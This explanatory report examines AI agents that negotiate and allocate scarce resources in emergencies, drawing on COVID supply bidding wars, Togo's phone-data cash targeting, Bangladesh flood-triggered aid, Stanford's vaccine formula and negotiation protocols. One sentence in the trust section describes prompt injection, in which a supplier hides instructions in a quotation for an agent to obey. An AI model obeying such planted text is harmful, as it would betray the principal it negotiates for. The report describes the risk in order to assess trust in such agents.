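# AI agents that negotiate and allocate resources in emergencies

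## What agents would decide in an emergency, and what trust requires

In computing, an agent is software that makes offers, decisions or other moves for a person or organisation, called its principal, without approval of each step. Some agents follow fixed rules or solve an optimisation problem. An LLM agent runs on a large language model, a program that reads and writes ordinary language, so it can answer a supplier's email or argue over a contract clause. In an emergency, agents could bargain over supplies for a hospital, fill the seats of an evacuation bus or divide a stock of medicine among clinics. Somebody would first have to delegate these decisions, which means giving an agent authority to make them without prior human approval. This authority can have a limit, called an authority limit, which is a fixed bound on what the agent may commit, such as a price, a quantity or a class of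 decision.

AI agents appeal to emergency managers largely because their agencies are short of staff. Greenberg and Anderson (2026) report in *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* that more than half of local emergency management agencies in the United States have at most one full-time employee. The work has also grown. Weather disasters costing at least $1 billion rose from about 13 a year in the 2010s to 23 a year between 2020 and 2024.

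Agents would make three kinds of decisions in an emergency. One is the terms of a supply contract. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Houston's chief procurement officer, Jerry Adams, agreed to pay a local property developer $5.50 apiece for 10,000 KN95 masks, which meet a Chinese standard similar to the American N95. Adams knew the price was high, but the city had no N95s close to delivery (Los Angeles Times, *California lost in the race for coronavirus face masks*, 2020). An agent in his place would have negotiated between the two sides' reservation values, the worst terms each would accept before walking away. Suppose Houston would have paid up to $7 and the seller would have taken $4. Each mask sold then creates a surplus of $3, the total gain from a deal compared with no deal. The price determines how the two sides divide that surplus, and $5.50 splits it evenly.

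Agents would also decide who gets a place on an evacuation bus. In *AI's growing role in wildfire response* (Falconer, 2026), Jason Fallon, who heads wildland fire intelligence at the US Wildland Fire Service, describes people at the end of a road who have no vehicles and need help to get out. If fifty of them are waiting and the next bus has thirty seats, someone must decide who boards. Price has no obvious role in that decision, and a later bus may come too late.

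The last of these is a share of scarce stock. At the start of March 2020, the US federal stockpile held 16,660 ventilators (Biesecker, 2020, *U.S. 'wasted' months before preparing for virus pandemic*), while the governor of New York said his state alone might need up to 40,000. Inside a hospital, the same shortage leads to triage, in which staff rank patients for treatment because they cannot treat them all at once.

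### What AI does in disaster response in 2026

At present, AI mostly informs such decisions, and people make them. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,179 AI products that could support emergency management in the United States. Most of them supply risk scores, forecasts, detections, transcripts or drafts for a process that people run. RAND, a research organisation, published the catalogue, which covers products on the market but does not measure how many agencies use them or how well they perform.

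Damage mapping is a typical use. CLARKE, a system from Texas A&M University, turns drone images into a building-by-building damage assessment in minutes. Responders used to wait 18 to 24 hours for one. By November 2026 its developers had trained 125 responders from 63 agencies, according to Texas A&M University's *Texas A&M disaster-response AI gains national recognition, expanded use among emergency responders* (2026). AI can also help responders decide where to search first. A model from North Carolina State University ranks census tracts by how likely their residents are to need rescue after a hurricane, using census data on who would struggle to leave and flood-insurance data on where flooding is likely. Its developers expect responders to search every area eventually and to use the ranking to set the order, according to NC State News' *New Tool Helps Responders ID Highest-Risk Areas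 for Post-Hurricane Rescue Efforts* (2026). Chatbots could also draft emergency alerts, which people often write badly, but Bittle (2026), in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, says the benefit depends on whether the public takes such messages seriously. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of emergency call centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. The 740 professionals surveyed wanted AI to begin with chores such as transcription and translation.

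A few projects come closer to allocation. Léonard Boussioux of the University of Washington and his colleagues predict how several fires would develop under different levels of suppression, then use a mathematical model to recommend where to send crews. Fallon told Falconer that fire officials remain in control of strategy. *As disaster costs rise, tech firms target emergency response* (Daftari, 2026) reports that a start-up called Ready2Go plans to use AI to help match requests for assistance with available resources. But Jensen and colleagues found little automation of coordination between organisations anywhere in the market. Among products for organisations that coordinate volunteers and donations, they found only one that supports work between organisations. An agent that negotiates or allocates resources between hospitals and agencies would therefore work in the part of the field with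 the least experience of automation.

### One allocator or several bargainers

Software could divide scarce goods in two ways. In the first, a central body applies an allocation rule, a stated procedure that turns claims, needs or bids into shares. Some relief programmes already release money by formula in this way. In the second, several agents bargain, each for a different principal, and no common rule determines the shares. The agents follow a shared protocol that sets who may make which offer when, and what counts as agreement.

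The distinction matters for trust because anyone can check a published allocation rule against its inputs, so disputes are about whether the rule is right and the inputs are true. When agents bargain, the result also depends on how well each one negotiates and what information and alternatives it has, and an agent that does its job perfectly can leave everyone else worse off.

American states experienced both arrangements in the spring of 2020. The federal government flew protective equipment to private distributors' existing customers and left the states to find their own supplies. Governor Andrew Cuomo of New York, whom Biesecker quotes, said it was "like being on eBay with 50 other states, bidding on a ventilator." At a hearing that July, recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Reviewing Federal and State Pandemic Supply Preparedness and Response* (2021), Representative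 Xochitl Torres Small said that states had competed with each other, with federal agencies and with foreign buyers, that prices had risen, and that inexperienced and unreliable brokers had entered the market.

Purchasing data that the Los Angeles Times obtained from 20 states and large cities show that late and smaller buyers did worse. Washington State bought early, when sellers were offering it N95s for $3 or less. Prices had doubled by the time other states began buying weeks later. Mississippi agreed to pay $6.50 each for more than 91,000 KN95s from a grocery business whose owner had pleaded guilty to federal fraud charges. Houston tried pooling its orders with nearby cities, counties and medical centres, but the large manufacturers were still busy with states ordering masks by the hundred million.

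The obvious remedy was a central allocator. A trade group of device makers asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to centralise the buying and allocation of ventilators, and on 30 March the government set up a task force under FEMA to help steer equipment to high-priority areas (Sherman, 2020, *Are states in a bidding war over medical gear with the feds?*). An audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found problems with this approach too (DHS OIG, 2021, *Lessons Learned from FEMA's Initial Response to COVID-19*). FEMA had a written process for allocating ventilators. States filled in a questionnaire on their usable machines, intensive-care beds, occupancy and other measures, and staff checked the answers against other data. FEMA had no such document for masks and gowns. Officials said they considered cases, deaths, available beds and several other factors,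 but they could not tell the auditors how much weight they gave each one.

Central allocation did not end the competition immediately either. In an April letter to emergency managers, FEMA administrator Peter Gaynor denied that the federal government was outbidding anyone (FEMA 2020). He said that its priority-rated orders were filled first and that the agency would work with states to resolve any conflict. For states whose orders were pushed back, the effect may have been much the same as being outbid.

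All of these negotiators were human. Software would have avoided some of their errors, and it could have compared thousands of offers in the time an official needs for one. But the bidding war happened because many buyers were competing for a fixed supply without a common rule. Faster bidders would not have changed that, and they might well have reached the high prices sooner.

### What an emergency changes

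In normal times, a purchasing department can ask for samples, check references and change supplier next quarter. A disaster takes away many of these options. In 2020, many states dropped their competitive bidding requirements and turned to vendors they had never dealt with. Brandon McConnell, one of the developers of the hurricane model at North Carolina State, says that responders also often work in an "information vacuum" during the first 48 hours. Most of the products that Jensen and colleagues catalogued need a continuous internet connection, which a disaster can cut. An agent that loses contact with its principal has to stop or carry on under old instructions, so the limit someone set on its authority beforehand may be the only control left.

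Negotiators in an emergency also lack a second chance. A hospital that overpays for masks may find the money elsewhere, but later bargaining can't compensate a patient who died waiting for a ventilator. In ordinary markets, the prospect of losing the next order discourages suppliers from cheating, but a broker who appeared last week has little to lose. According to Torres Small, FEMA awarded a $10 million contract for testing equipment to a company that had existed for six days, then warned states not to use the equipment because of suspected contamination.

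The US Government Accountability Office, which Falconer cites, has warned that limited data on rare events can hinder AI forecasts of extreme wildfires. An allocation agent would face the same difficulty because its developers would have data on many routine purchases but very few pandemics. Demonstrations do not make up for this lack of data. Mary Jo Flynn-Nevins of the International Association of Emergency Managers told Daftari that vendors often show their products on controlled scenarios and clean data.

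### A depot with 100 units of oxygen

The claims that go into an allocation matter as much as the rule for dividing the supply. For example, a depot might have 100 units of oxygen when hospital A needs 80 and hospital B needs 60. The simplest rule divides the oxygen in proportion to claims, so A receives 100 × 80/140, or about 57 units, and B receives about 43. Each hospital gets about 71% of what it needs, which most people would call fair.

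The depot, however, can only divide the units according to claimed needs. A's true need is private information, meaning that only A knows it, and the same would apply to its true stock or cost. If A claims 120, its share rises to 100 × 120/180, or about 67 units, and B's falls to about 33.

| A claims | B claims | A receives | B receives | A's need met | B's need met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 | 57 | 43 | 71% | 71% |
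| 120 | 60 | 67 | 33 | 83% | 56% |
| 240 | 60 | 80 | 20 | 100% | 33% |
| 120 | 90 | 57 | 43 | 71% | 71% |

With a claim of 240, A gets everything it needs and B goes two-thirds short. If A instead inflates its claim by half and B, expecting this, does the same, each gets the share it would have got with accurate claims, but the depot receives claims for 210 units when the real need is 140. Anyone using those claims to order next week's oxygen would order far too much.

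An allocation rule is strategyproof if no party can gain by misreporting. The proportional rule fails this test, but an equal split with a cap passes. Each hospital gets 50 units unless it claims less, in which case the other gets the remainder. A gets 50 whether it claims 80, 120 or 240, and claiming less than 50 would only deprive it of oxygen it needs. This assumes that neither hospital has any use for oxygen beyond its need. The equal split removes the incentive to lie, but it ignores that A has more patients to treat, so A gets 63% of its need and B gets 83%.

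The alternative is to keep the proportional rule and check the claims, as FEMA did with its ventilator questionnaire. Checking is also difficult, as a 2021 dispute over oxygen in Delhi showed. During India's second wave of COVID-19, an official audit group compared the 1,140 tonnes that the Delhi government claimed to have consumed with the 289 tonnes calculated from a formula based on bed capacity. The Hindu reported the group's interim finding of a "gross discrepancy". Scroll.in called the fourfold figure a gross exaggeration and pointed to a note by Sandeep Budhiraja, the group's only member from outside government. LiveLaw's *COVID19* (2021) reports that, at a Supreme Court hearing weeks earlier, Justice Chandrachud had told the central government that its formula might grossly underestimate what Delhi required. A large gap between claim and formula therefore shows that something is wrong,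 but not which of the two. An agent that automatically cut every claim down to the formula would prevent exaggerated claims from succeeding, but it could still leave a hospital without oxygen.

### Four questions of trust

Whether to trust an agent with such a decision is really four questions, and a good answer to one settles none of the others.

Trusting an agent to negotiate requires checking that it serves its principal, which human negotiators do not always do. RT Magazine, relaying a CNN story, described a congressional staff report which held that federal officials accepted the ventilator maker Philips's first offer in March 2020, at a higher price than any other American purchaser agreed to with the company in that period. The staff put the possible overpayment at up to $500 million. Comparing prices with those of other buyers would work equally well as a check on software agents.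 LLM agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an agent obeys text planted in a message or document as if it were an instruction. A supplier could hide such text in a quotation.

Even a perfectly loyal agent can act on the other side's false claims about supply or need. According to the Los Angeles Times, California spent $800 million with a politically connected company and did not get most of the masks it had ordered. FEMA cancelled a $55 million order for 10 million respirators after a tactical-training company failed to supply them. While governors were pleading for ventilators, President Trump accused some of them of exaggerating their needs. Errors can look like exaggeration from the outside. DHS OIG found that 384 of 4,280 requests in FEMA's system were repeats, which inflated the apparent need whether or not anyone meant to.

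**Is the joint outcome fair and efficient?** An outcome is efficient if no alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off. Fairness needs a further standard. In the oxygen depot example, equal amounts and equal fractions of need are both reasonable standards, but they conflict. Loyal agents guarantee neither fairness nor efficiency. Steven Haynes, an entrepreneur who sold masks to three states, said that New York bought everything with little regard for price, after which nobody wanted to sell for less. New York's purchasing office served its principal well, but Mississippi and Houston bore part of the cost.

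**Can someone stop or correct the agent in time?** Limits on an agent's authority cap the damage it can do before anyone notices. Shadow mode also helps. The system runs on live cases while humans make the decisions, and its operators compare its choices with theirs before any of its choices take effect. Correction also requires a record of what was done. FEMA's staff removed duplicates and errors from the request data by hand, which reduced the number of requests for January to March 2020 from 4,280 to 2,772. They had not documented the steps, so neither they nor the auditors could later establish whether the cleaned figures were right. The audit came out in September 2021, seventeen months after the last request it examined.

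## Formulas that have already allocated aid and vaccines

In 2020, the government of Togo, the United Nations in Bangladesh and Stanford's hospital in California each used a formula to decide who would get emergency cash or vaccine first. Nobody bargained over the shares once the formula was running. These allocations are a baseline for judging negotiating agents, because an organisation that can write a good rule in advance has little reason to delegate the decision to them. However, Stanford soon abandoned its formula, and the other two missed many people who needed the money.

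### Togo: estimating poverty from phone records

Togo launched Novissi, a cash programme for people hit by its COVID-19 lockdown, on 8 April 2020. The government had no register of household incomes, and its last census, from 2011, did not record wealth. Its voter roll, updated in late 2019, listed people's stated occupations, so the programme began by paying informal workers in and around the capital, Lomé. They could register and receive the money on any basic phone. Women got about $22.50 a month and men about $20. This phase paid roughly 510,000 people, but informal work in the capital does not reliably identify the country's poorest people.

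For the next phase the government worked with GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, and with a group of economists. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe how they chose the recipients. They started with existing estimates, made from satellite images, of the relative wealth of every 2.4 km square in Togo. They averaged these for each canton, the smallest administrative unit, weighting by population. The government then limited the programme to the 100 poorest of the 397 cantons.

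They then had to find the poorest people in those cantons. In September 2020, Togo's statistics institute surveyed 8,915 mobile subscribers by phone about their assets and living conditions. The answers gave each person a score on a proxy means test, which estimates how much a household consumes from facts that are easier to ask about. The researchers trained a machine-learning model to predict these scores from the same people's phone records, so that it could score subscribers whom nobody had interviewed. According to *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024), a study of rural Togo, such records include the time, type and amount of a mobile-money payment, both phone numbers and both parties' balances.

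The budget covered 29% of people in the eligible cantons. People received five monthly transfers if they registered and the model ranked them poor enough. *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo* (2021) reports that the transfers were paid between November 2020 and August 2021.

Aiken and colleagues judged the method by its exclusion error, the share of the poorest 29% whom it wrongly leaves out. They calculated this error for the rural programme and for a hypothetical national one, and compared it with the errors of other ways of choosing recipients.

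| Method | Exclusion error, rural programme | Exclusion error, simulated national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Informal workers (the original rule) | 78% | 76% |
| Workers in the poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| Asset index | 70% | 46% |
| Ten-question poverty scorecard | no data | 40% |
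| Proxy means test for every household | no data | 37% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |

The phone method performed better than every other option available for the rural programme, but it still missed 53% of the poorest 29%, the group it was meant to reach. Each method selects as many people as there are in that group, so 53% of the people the phone method selected were outside it. Many of them were still poor, since more than half of Togo's population lives below the poverty line.

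The paper's headline result is a 4–21% reduction in exclusion errors compared with geographic targeting. These are relative changes, and the range spans both columns of the table. Errors fell from 67% to 53% in the rural programme, a 21% reduction, and from 52% to 50% in the simulated national one, a 4% reduction. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the field, wrongly applies the whole range to the rural programme, where the reduction was between 13% and 21%.

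Methods that use a full social registry, with data on every household, would have made fewer exclusion errors. Their error rates would have been 46% or 37%, compared with 50% for the phone method, a relative increase of 9–35%. But Togo had no registry and no time to build one in a pandemic. The 37% also assumes a perfectly calibrated test, and real tests get less accurate every year after calibration.

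The rural figures have a further weakness. The phone survey could not measure consumption, so the researchers used the proxy means test both to train the model and to measure its errors. That test captures only about 48% of the variation in consumption, so the model's error against actual poverty in those cantons is unknown and could well be higher than 53%.

The formula also goes out of date. When the model or phone records were about 18 months old, precision dropped by 10–14%, enough to cancel most of the advantage over geographic targeting. Togo's model worked because somebody paid for a new survey just before the expansion. *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022) reports that models trained on the Togolese data also perform differently from region to region.

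Many people never received a score from the model. Only about 40% of those eligible tried to register. Of the 245,454 subscribers who tried, 176,517 succeeded, after an average of four attempts. In November and December 2020, 27% of registrations matched no phone history, probably because people had bought new SIM cards or rarely used their old ones. The most serious barrier was not having a phone. In rural Togo, 71% of men owned a phone in 2018–2019 but only 33% of women did, so even a model that treated men and women equally could pay far fewer women. A fairness audit found that the model was no more likely to wrongly exclude poor women than poor men, but the audit covered only households with phone records.

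*Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022) tested whether phone records could identify the very poorest households in an Afghan anti-poverty programme. In part of its analysis, households without a phone got the highest priority. That is sensible when lacking a phone is a sign of poverty, but it requires a way to deliver the money other than by phone. In July 2026, *Poverty Mapping* still listed people without phones among the method's main practical limits.

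### Bangladesh: cash released by a flood forecast

Aid agencies usually appeal for money after a disaster, and donors then decide what to give. This process can be slow and open to political influence, and Lydia Poole of the Centre for Disaster Protection, a disaster-finance research body, is among those who have argued for acting earlier for these reasons. In Bangladesh's severe flood of 2019, cash from the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) reached households 100 days after the water peaked.

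The agencies agreed beforehand on the terms of aid for the 2020 monsoon. Their agreement, in Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* (2020), set aside $5.34 million. The World Food Programme (WFP) would get $4.25 million for cash transfers, the Food and Agriculture Organization $500,000 to protect livestock, seeds and tools, and the UN Population Fund $589,084 for women's health and safety. Each household chosen for cash would receive 4,500 taka, about $53. The document also listed criteria for choosing households, such as being headed by a woman or owning no land. CERF prepared signed approval letters in advance, and once the trigger was reached there would be "no time or opportunity to make any changes to the projects".

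The trigger had two stages, both tied to one gauging station, Bahadurabad on the Jamuna River:

- *Readiness.* A forecast ten days ahead gives a better than 50% chance that the river's flow will exceed 100,000 cubic metres a second over three days, which happens about one year in five. Agencies may then spend money on preparations.
- *Activation.* A forecast five days ahead puts the water at least 0.85 metres above the government's danger level of 19.5 metres. The cash goes out.

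*Flood 2020, Trigger Analysis Bangladesh* (Hassan, 2021) explains why the trigger was set at 0.85 metres above the danger level. Villagers said they had to leave once water covered the floor of the house, which in the area surveyed happened at about one metre above the danger level. The five-day forecast is typically wrong by 15 to 30 centimetres, so the designers set the trigger 15 centimetres lower. They would rather pay out for a flood that fell slightly short of one metre than miss one that forced people to leave.

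Hassan also tested the two stages against the record since 1987. The readiness stage would have triggered in five separate years. The river then rose past the activation level in two of them, 1988 and 2019, but not in 1995, 2003 or 2004. It also passed the activation level in 2013, 2016 and 2017 without any readiness signal, so the readiness stage missed three of the five floods. The 2017 flood affected 6.9 million people.

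These errors are less serious than they might seem. After a false alarm, agencies would have spent only the agreed preparation costs, and they had to return the rest of the money at the end of the season. After a miss, the five-day forecast could still have released the money, but with half the time to deliver it. The Red Cross and Red Crescent could not have gone ahead at all, and their share covered 6,000 households, including some of the hardest to reach. The agencies knew about the problem when they signed, because the agreement put the chance that a readiness alarm would lead to activation at 40%. Eight cases are too few to estimate an error rate with any confidence. They also compare only the first-stage alarms with what the river did, so they provide little evidence of how often the five-day forecast would have been wrong.

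UN officials gave final approval on 26 June. The readiness trigger was met on 4 July, and CERF released the funds within four hours, faster than ever before. The activation trigger was met on 11 July, and WFP sent the first payments on 14 July. The river passed the trigger level that day, a day earlier than forecast, and peaked on 16 July.

Even this short formula left room for interpretation. On 29 June, three days after the approval, an earlier wave had crossed the activation level and stayed above it for 39 hours. Hassan writes that it did not count because the rule required a predicted duration of 72 hours. The agreement states a three-day condition for the readiness stage but none for the activation stage. Under a literal reading, a forecast of that first wave could have released the money. The forecast itself also involved human judgement, since staff at the national flood centre use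 their own judgement to enter some of the model's inputs by hand.

A forecast for one gauge also gives little information about which villages will flood. A separate tool predicted that 133 unions, the local administrative areas, would pass the damage limit on 15 July, and the official flood map for that day showed 129. The district counts differed more. The tool predicted 24 unions in Kurigram, where the map showed 41, and 55 in Jamalpur, where the map showed 39. Hassan notes that only a field survey could establish whether the tool or the map was right.

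### What the early cash did

*The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) measured how the payments affected households. WFP had targeted 40,000 households and reached 38,000 by phone. It paid 23,434, all through bKash, the only mobile-wallet company it had time to contract with. The comparison group was households on the same lists that got nothing because their bKash accounts were inactive, blocked or wrongly recorded. The researchers conducted phone surveys 10 to 12 weeks later with 6,803 households selected for payment and 2,235 others.

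Recipients had taken about 9% more precautions before the flood peaked. About 21% moved their animals to safety, for example, compared with 17% of the comparison group. Their losses of livestock, belongings and crops were slightly smaller. Three months later, children in about 84% of recipient households had eaten three meals the day before, compared with 80% in the comparison group. Recipients' life satisfaction averaged 2.4 on a ten-point scale instead of 2.0, in a country where the average is 5. The largest difference was in hunger during the flood. In a smaller survey five months afterwards, 29% of the comparison group recalled that an adult had gone a whole day without food, and recipients were 62% less likely to report this.

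By that second survey, the differences in children's meals and life satisfaction had disappeared, although adults in recipient households were eating better. The study was not randomised, so people who keep a wallet active may differ from others in ways the survey missed. Recipients had slightly more schooling, but the results for meals and life satisfaction also appeared among respondents with no schooling, which makes schooling a less likely explanation. Some of the benefit may also have come from recipients taking the sudden payment as a warning.

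The study cannot show that cash before a flood works better than the same cash just after it, because nobody in the comparison group received cash promptly after the flood. An earlier version, *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021), reported less costly borrowing and a small gain from receiving the money a day sooner. In the 2026 article, the effect on borrowing is not statistically significant, and neither is the gain from a single day after correction for the number of outcomes tested. The case for speed rests on the finding that people went less hungry during the hundred days they would otherwise have waited.

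The approach has since grown. In July 2024, while protests and curfews restricted movement, a second activation delivered roughly $8.9 million in aid to around 600,000 people, according to the United Nations in Bangladesh. Agencies would have struggled to negotiate and deliver a new programme that month. OCHA's *Anticipatory Action Framework* (2025) updated the flood agreement with better forecasting models and more money. By 2026, organisations in Bangladesh had set aside more than $20 million for 26 such frameworks, covering floods, cyclones, heatwaves, cold waves and landslides. In July 2026, BSS's *WFP activates pre-flood assistance in CHT vulnerable areas* (2026) reported a new activation in the Chittagong Hill Tracts, far from the Jamuna.

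The agencies still had to negotiate who would get how much, for what and on which signal. They had a little over two months, according to the Centre for Disaster Protection's *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh*, and finished before anyone knew whether or where the river would flood. An agency that disliked its share could object in June without delaying anyone's food, and none could use a rising river to get better terms.

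### Stanford: a blank field that counted as zero

Stanford Medicine expected to vaccinate 5,000 staff in its first wave in December 2020, and it ranked staff with a points formula. STAT News' *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* (2020) explains that the formula was a set of hand-written rules and involved no machine learning. RTInsights' *Stanford’s Vaccine Mishap Blamed on Complex Algorithm* lists the inputs as age, job role, department and the share of COVID tests collected in each role or department.

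Stanford's hospital had about 1,300 residents and fellows, doctors in training who treat patients on the wards, but only seven residents were on the list for its first 5,000 vaccines. According to Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020), which carried ProPublica's reporting, higher-ranking doctors with less risk of catching the virus from patients were given priority over them.

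Location and age account for most of the low priority that Stanford's vaccine formula gave resident doctors. Residents rotate between departments, so the records did not assign them to a unit. Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020) reports that the formula therefore gave them zero points for location. They also received fewer points for age because they are young.

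A blank field can greatly change someone's priority, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a formula gives up to five points for age and up to five for the risk of infection where someone works. A 60-year-old in a quiet office gets four points for age and one for location, for a total of five. A 30-year-old resident doctor on a COVID ward should rank higher, with one point for age and five for location. But if her location isn't on file, the formula treats her unknown risk as no risk, so she gets only one point and falls close to the bottom.

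RTInsights blames the number of factors in Stanford's formula, which was higher than at other hospitals. Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line* reports that the University of California's medical centre in San Francisco used a simpler rule, giving priority to the employees with the most patient contact, including janitors, and that the Kaiser hospitals did much the same. But complexity doesn't fully explain the error, since the invented formula above has only two inputs and fails in the same way. Counting the people on the finished list by job title would have exposed the error in minutes, however many factors the formula used.

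Apparently nobody made that count before staff received their notices, and the people most likely to spot the gap had no chance to. Angela Primbas, a resident, told The Stanford Daily (*Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm*) that residents, senior doctors, programme directors and department chairs had no part in the decision.

SorryWatch's *Why would we second guess the algorithm*, a post on a blog about public apologies, reports that Stanford's administration had realised its mistake by Tuesday 15 December, three days before the first injections. Residents contacted the vaccine task force, which allegedly left the list unchanged. That Friday, about 100 residents and fellows protested at Stanford's event to celebrate the first doses, and a director told them that the algorithm "clearly didn't work" (BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020)). The chief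 medical officer apologised, and Stanford dropped the original formula and gave residents more doses. Unlike the other two formulas, it did not go through later rounds of testing.

### Checking a rule and appealing against it

| | Open to checking before release | Who missed out | What they could do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novissi | Error rates on a survey sample | People without phones, and over half of the poorest who had them | Little: no single fact determines a score |
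| Bangladesh flood cash | Trigger, sums, criteria and past false alarms | Households without an active account at one company | WFP's complaints hotline was for participating households |
| Stanford | The full list of names, by job | Nearly all residents | Complain to the task force, then protest |

The Bangladesh rule was the easiest to check, because outsiders could compare a published threshold with a river gauge. The government could measure how often Novissi's model was wrong overall, but applicants could not have worked out why they were rejected, which would have made the decision harder to contest. Aiken and colleagues also tried a rule that anyone could understand, paying the subscribers who spent least on calls and texts. It was less accurate than the model, missing 68% of the poorest, and people could have learned to cheat it by spending less.

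Only Stanford's excluded staff got a quick correction, and they got it outside any appeals process. They were doctors who worked in the building, knew the people in charge and could attract reporters. A woman in rural Togo without a phone had none of these advantages, nor did a Bangladeshi household with a blocked account. The household may not have known a payment existed, since WFP's callers did not say a flood was coming or promise money. People like them need a formal appeal route far more than the Stanford residents did.

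### What negotiating agents would have to beat

A fixed rule is easier to test on past records than a bargaining agent is. Hassan could run the flood trigger through more than thirty years of records because the river would have behaved the same way under any rule. Nobody can test a bargaining agent on past negotiations this way, because the other side would have made different offers to a different agent. Agencies that want the money also can't exaggerate a river level, whereas the hospitals in the oxygen example could exaggerate their claims. The household lists and the forecasters' manual inputs could still contain errors, but no agency could increase its share by overstating its need in July.

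In Bangladesh the money moved within four hours, so faster bargaining would have gained little. Checking tens of thousands of phone accounts later caused delays and left households out. About 14,600 households answered WFP's call but received nothing, many because they had no working bKash account. Yet 97% of the households surveyed had access to some digital wallet, and bKash was one of 16 providers.

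Getting payments through is a more promising job for an agent than reopening the shares. In the ten days between the readiness trigger and the first payments, it could have negotiated terms with a second wallet company, within a price limit fixed in June, and matched the rejected households to accounts that worked. It could also have proposed moving money from Jamalpur to Kurigram when the flood map differed from the forecast. That task is harder to delegate, because some households would lose a payment they were about to receive, and Hassan could not tell from the data which map was correct.

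## Agents that coordinate convoys, rescue teams and evacuations

An allocation formula needs somebody to run it and a way to send out the results, and rescuers may have neither. *Agent-Based Coalition Formation in Disaster Response Applications* (Bölöni, Khan and Turgut, 2007) reports that police officers could use their radios only as walkie-talkies after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005. Teams in that position have to work out among themselves who goes where and who travels with whom. Computer scientists have designed protocols for such problems since at least 1980, and more recently they have tried LLM agents on them. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulations with honest agents, and in many of these the agents also share a single goal.

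### Contract Net: announcing a task and taking bids

Contract Net is a protocol for giving each task to the machine best placed to do it. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, designed it for networks of computers and sensors with no central controller. The machine with a task to give out is the manager, and the one that takes it on is the contractor. Any machine can play either part, and a contractor can split its task and become the manager of the pieces. The protocol has four steps:

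1. *Call.* The manager announces the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid must contain and a deadline.
2. *Bid.* Each idle machine that meets the conditions ranks the tasks it has heard about and bids on the one that suits it best.
3. *Award.* The manager ranks the bids. It can award the task as soon as a satisfactory bid arrives, without waiting for the deadline.
4. *Report.* The contractor does the work and sends back the result. If the contractor fails, the manager can announce the task again.

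Suppose a coordinator needs a boat to fetch 12 people from a school roof. Her software announces the job to boats with at least 12 seats, and each bid includes an arrival time. Boat A has eight seats, so it does not bid. Boat B could be there in 20 minutes and boat C in 10, so C gets the job. If C's engine fails on the way, the software announces the job again and B can take it.

In Smith's design, bids are binding, and a machine that wins two tasks does them in the order the awards arrive. An urgent rescue could therefore wait behind a minor errand, a problem Smith recognised and was still working on. When almost every machine is busy, the manager's announcements go unanswered and fill the radio channel. Smith's remedy was to reverse the procedure, so that a machine announces when it becomes free and a manager sends it a task directly. In a large disaster, where jobs outnumber crews for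 days, the reversed procedure would probably be the usual one.

The protocol doesn't check whether bids are true. Smith's machines worked together on one problem, so they had no incentive to exaggerate. If boat C is 25 minutes away but its crew claims 10 to get the job, C still wins, and the people on the roof wait five minutes longer than they would have for B.

An LLM agent's bid can be unreliable even when it is honest. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes bids made up of an agent's confidence, estimated cost and estimated time. A coordinator can't check an agent's confidence the way she can count the seats in a boat. *COALESCE* (2025), a paper on LLM agents that outsource work to each other, notes that the agents' skills are often hard to quantify and that they don't perform a task the same way every time. This makes it harder to compare bids and to judge whether a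 contractor has delivered.

### The Zeuthen rule: who concedes next

Contract Net assigns tasks, but teams with different destinations may also need to negotiate terms, and their software may come from different developers. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996) argue in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains* that the rules of interaction matter especially when machines have separate designers.

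The textbook method for negotiation between two agents is the monotonic concession protocol, which Endriss (2006) describes in *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*. In each round, both agents propose a deal at the same time. After the first round, each must either repeat its last offer or make one that is better for the other agent. They agree when one of them values the other's offer at least as highly as its own. If both repeat their last offers in the same round, the negotiation fails and each gets nothing.

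The economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed a rule for who should concede next. Each agent calculates how willing it is to risk failure:

Z₁ = (u₁(x₁) − u₁(x₂)) / u₁(x₁)

Here x₁ is agent 1's own offer, x₂ is the other agent's offer, and u₁ is the value of an offer to agent 1. The top of the fraction is what agent 1 loses by giving in, and the bottom is what it loses if the talks fail. The result is the highest chance of failure at which holding out is still worthwhile for agent 1. The agent with the lower result concedes enough that the other must concede next. If the results are equal, both concede.

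In an invented example, two rescue teams must cross a flooded district together and choose where to meet. The value of a meeting point to a team is the number of minutes it saves that team compared with going round the district alone.

| Meeting point | Team 1 saves | Team 2 saves | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| School | 30 | 6 | 180 |
| Church | 24 | 12 | 288 |
| Bridge | 18 | 20 | 360 |
| Depot | 8 | 25 | 200 |

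Each team opens with its own favourite, and the talks take four rounds.

| Round | Team 1 offers | Team 2 offers | Team 1's risk figure | Team 2's risk figure | Next to concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | School | Depot | 22/30 = 0.73 | 19/25 = 0.76 | Team 1 |
| 2 | Church | Depot | 16/24 = 0.67 | 13/25 = 0.52 | Team 2 |
| 3 | Church | Bridge | 6/24 = 0.25 | 8/20 = 0.40 | Team 1 |
| 4 | Bridge | Bridge | | | Agreed |

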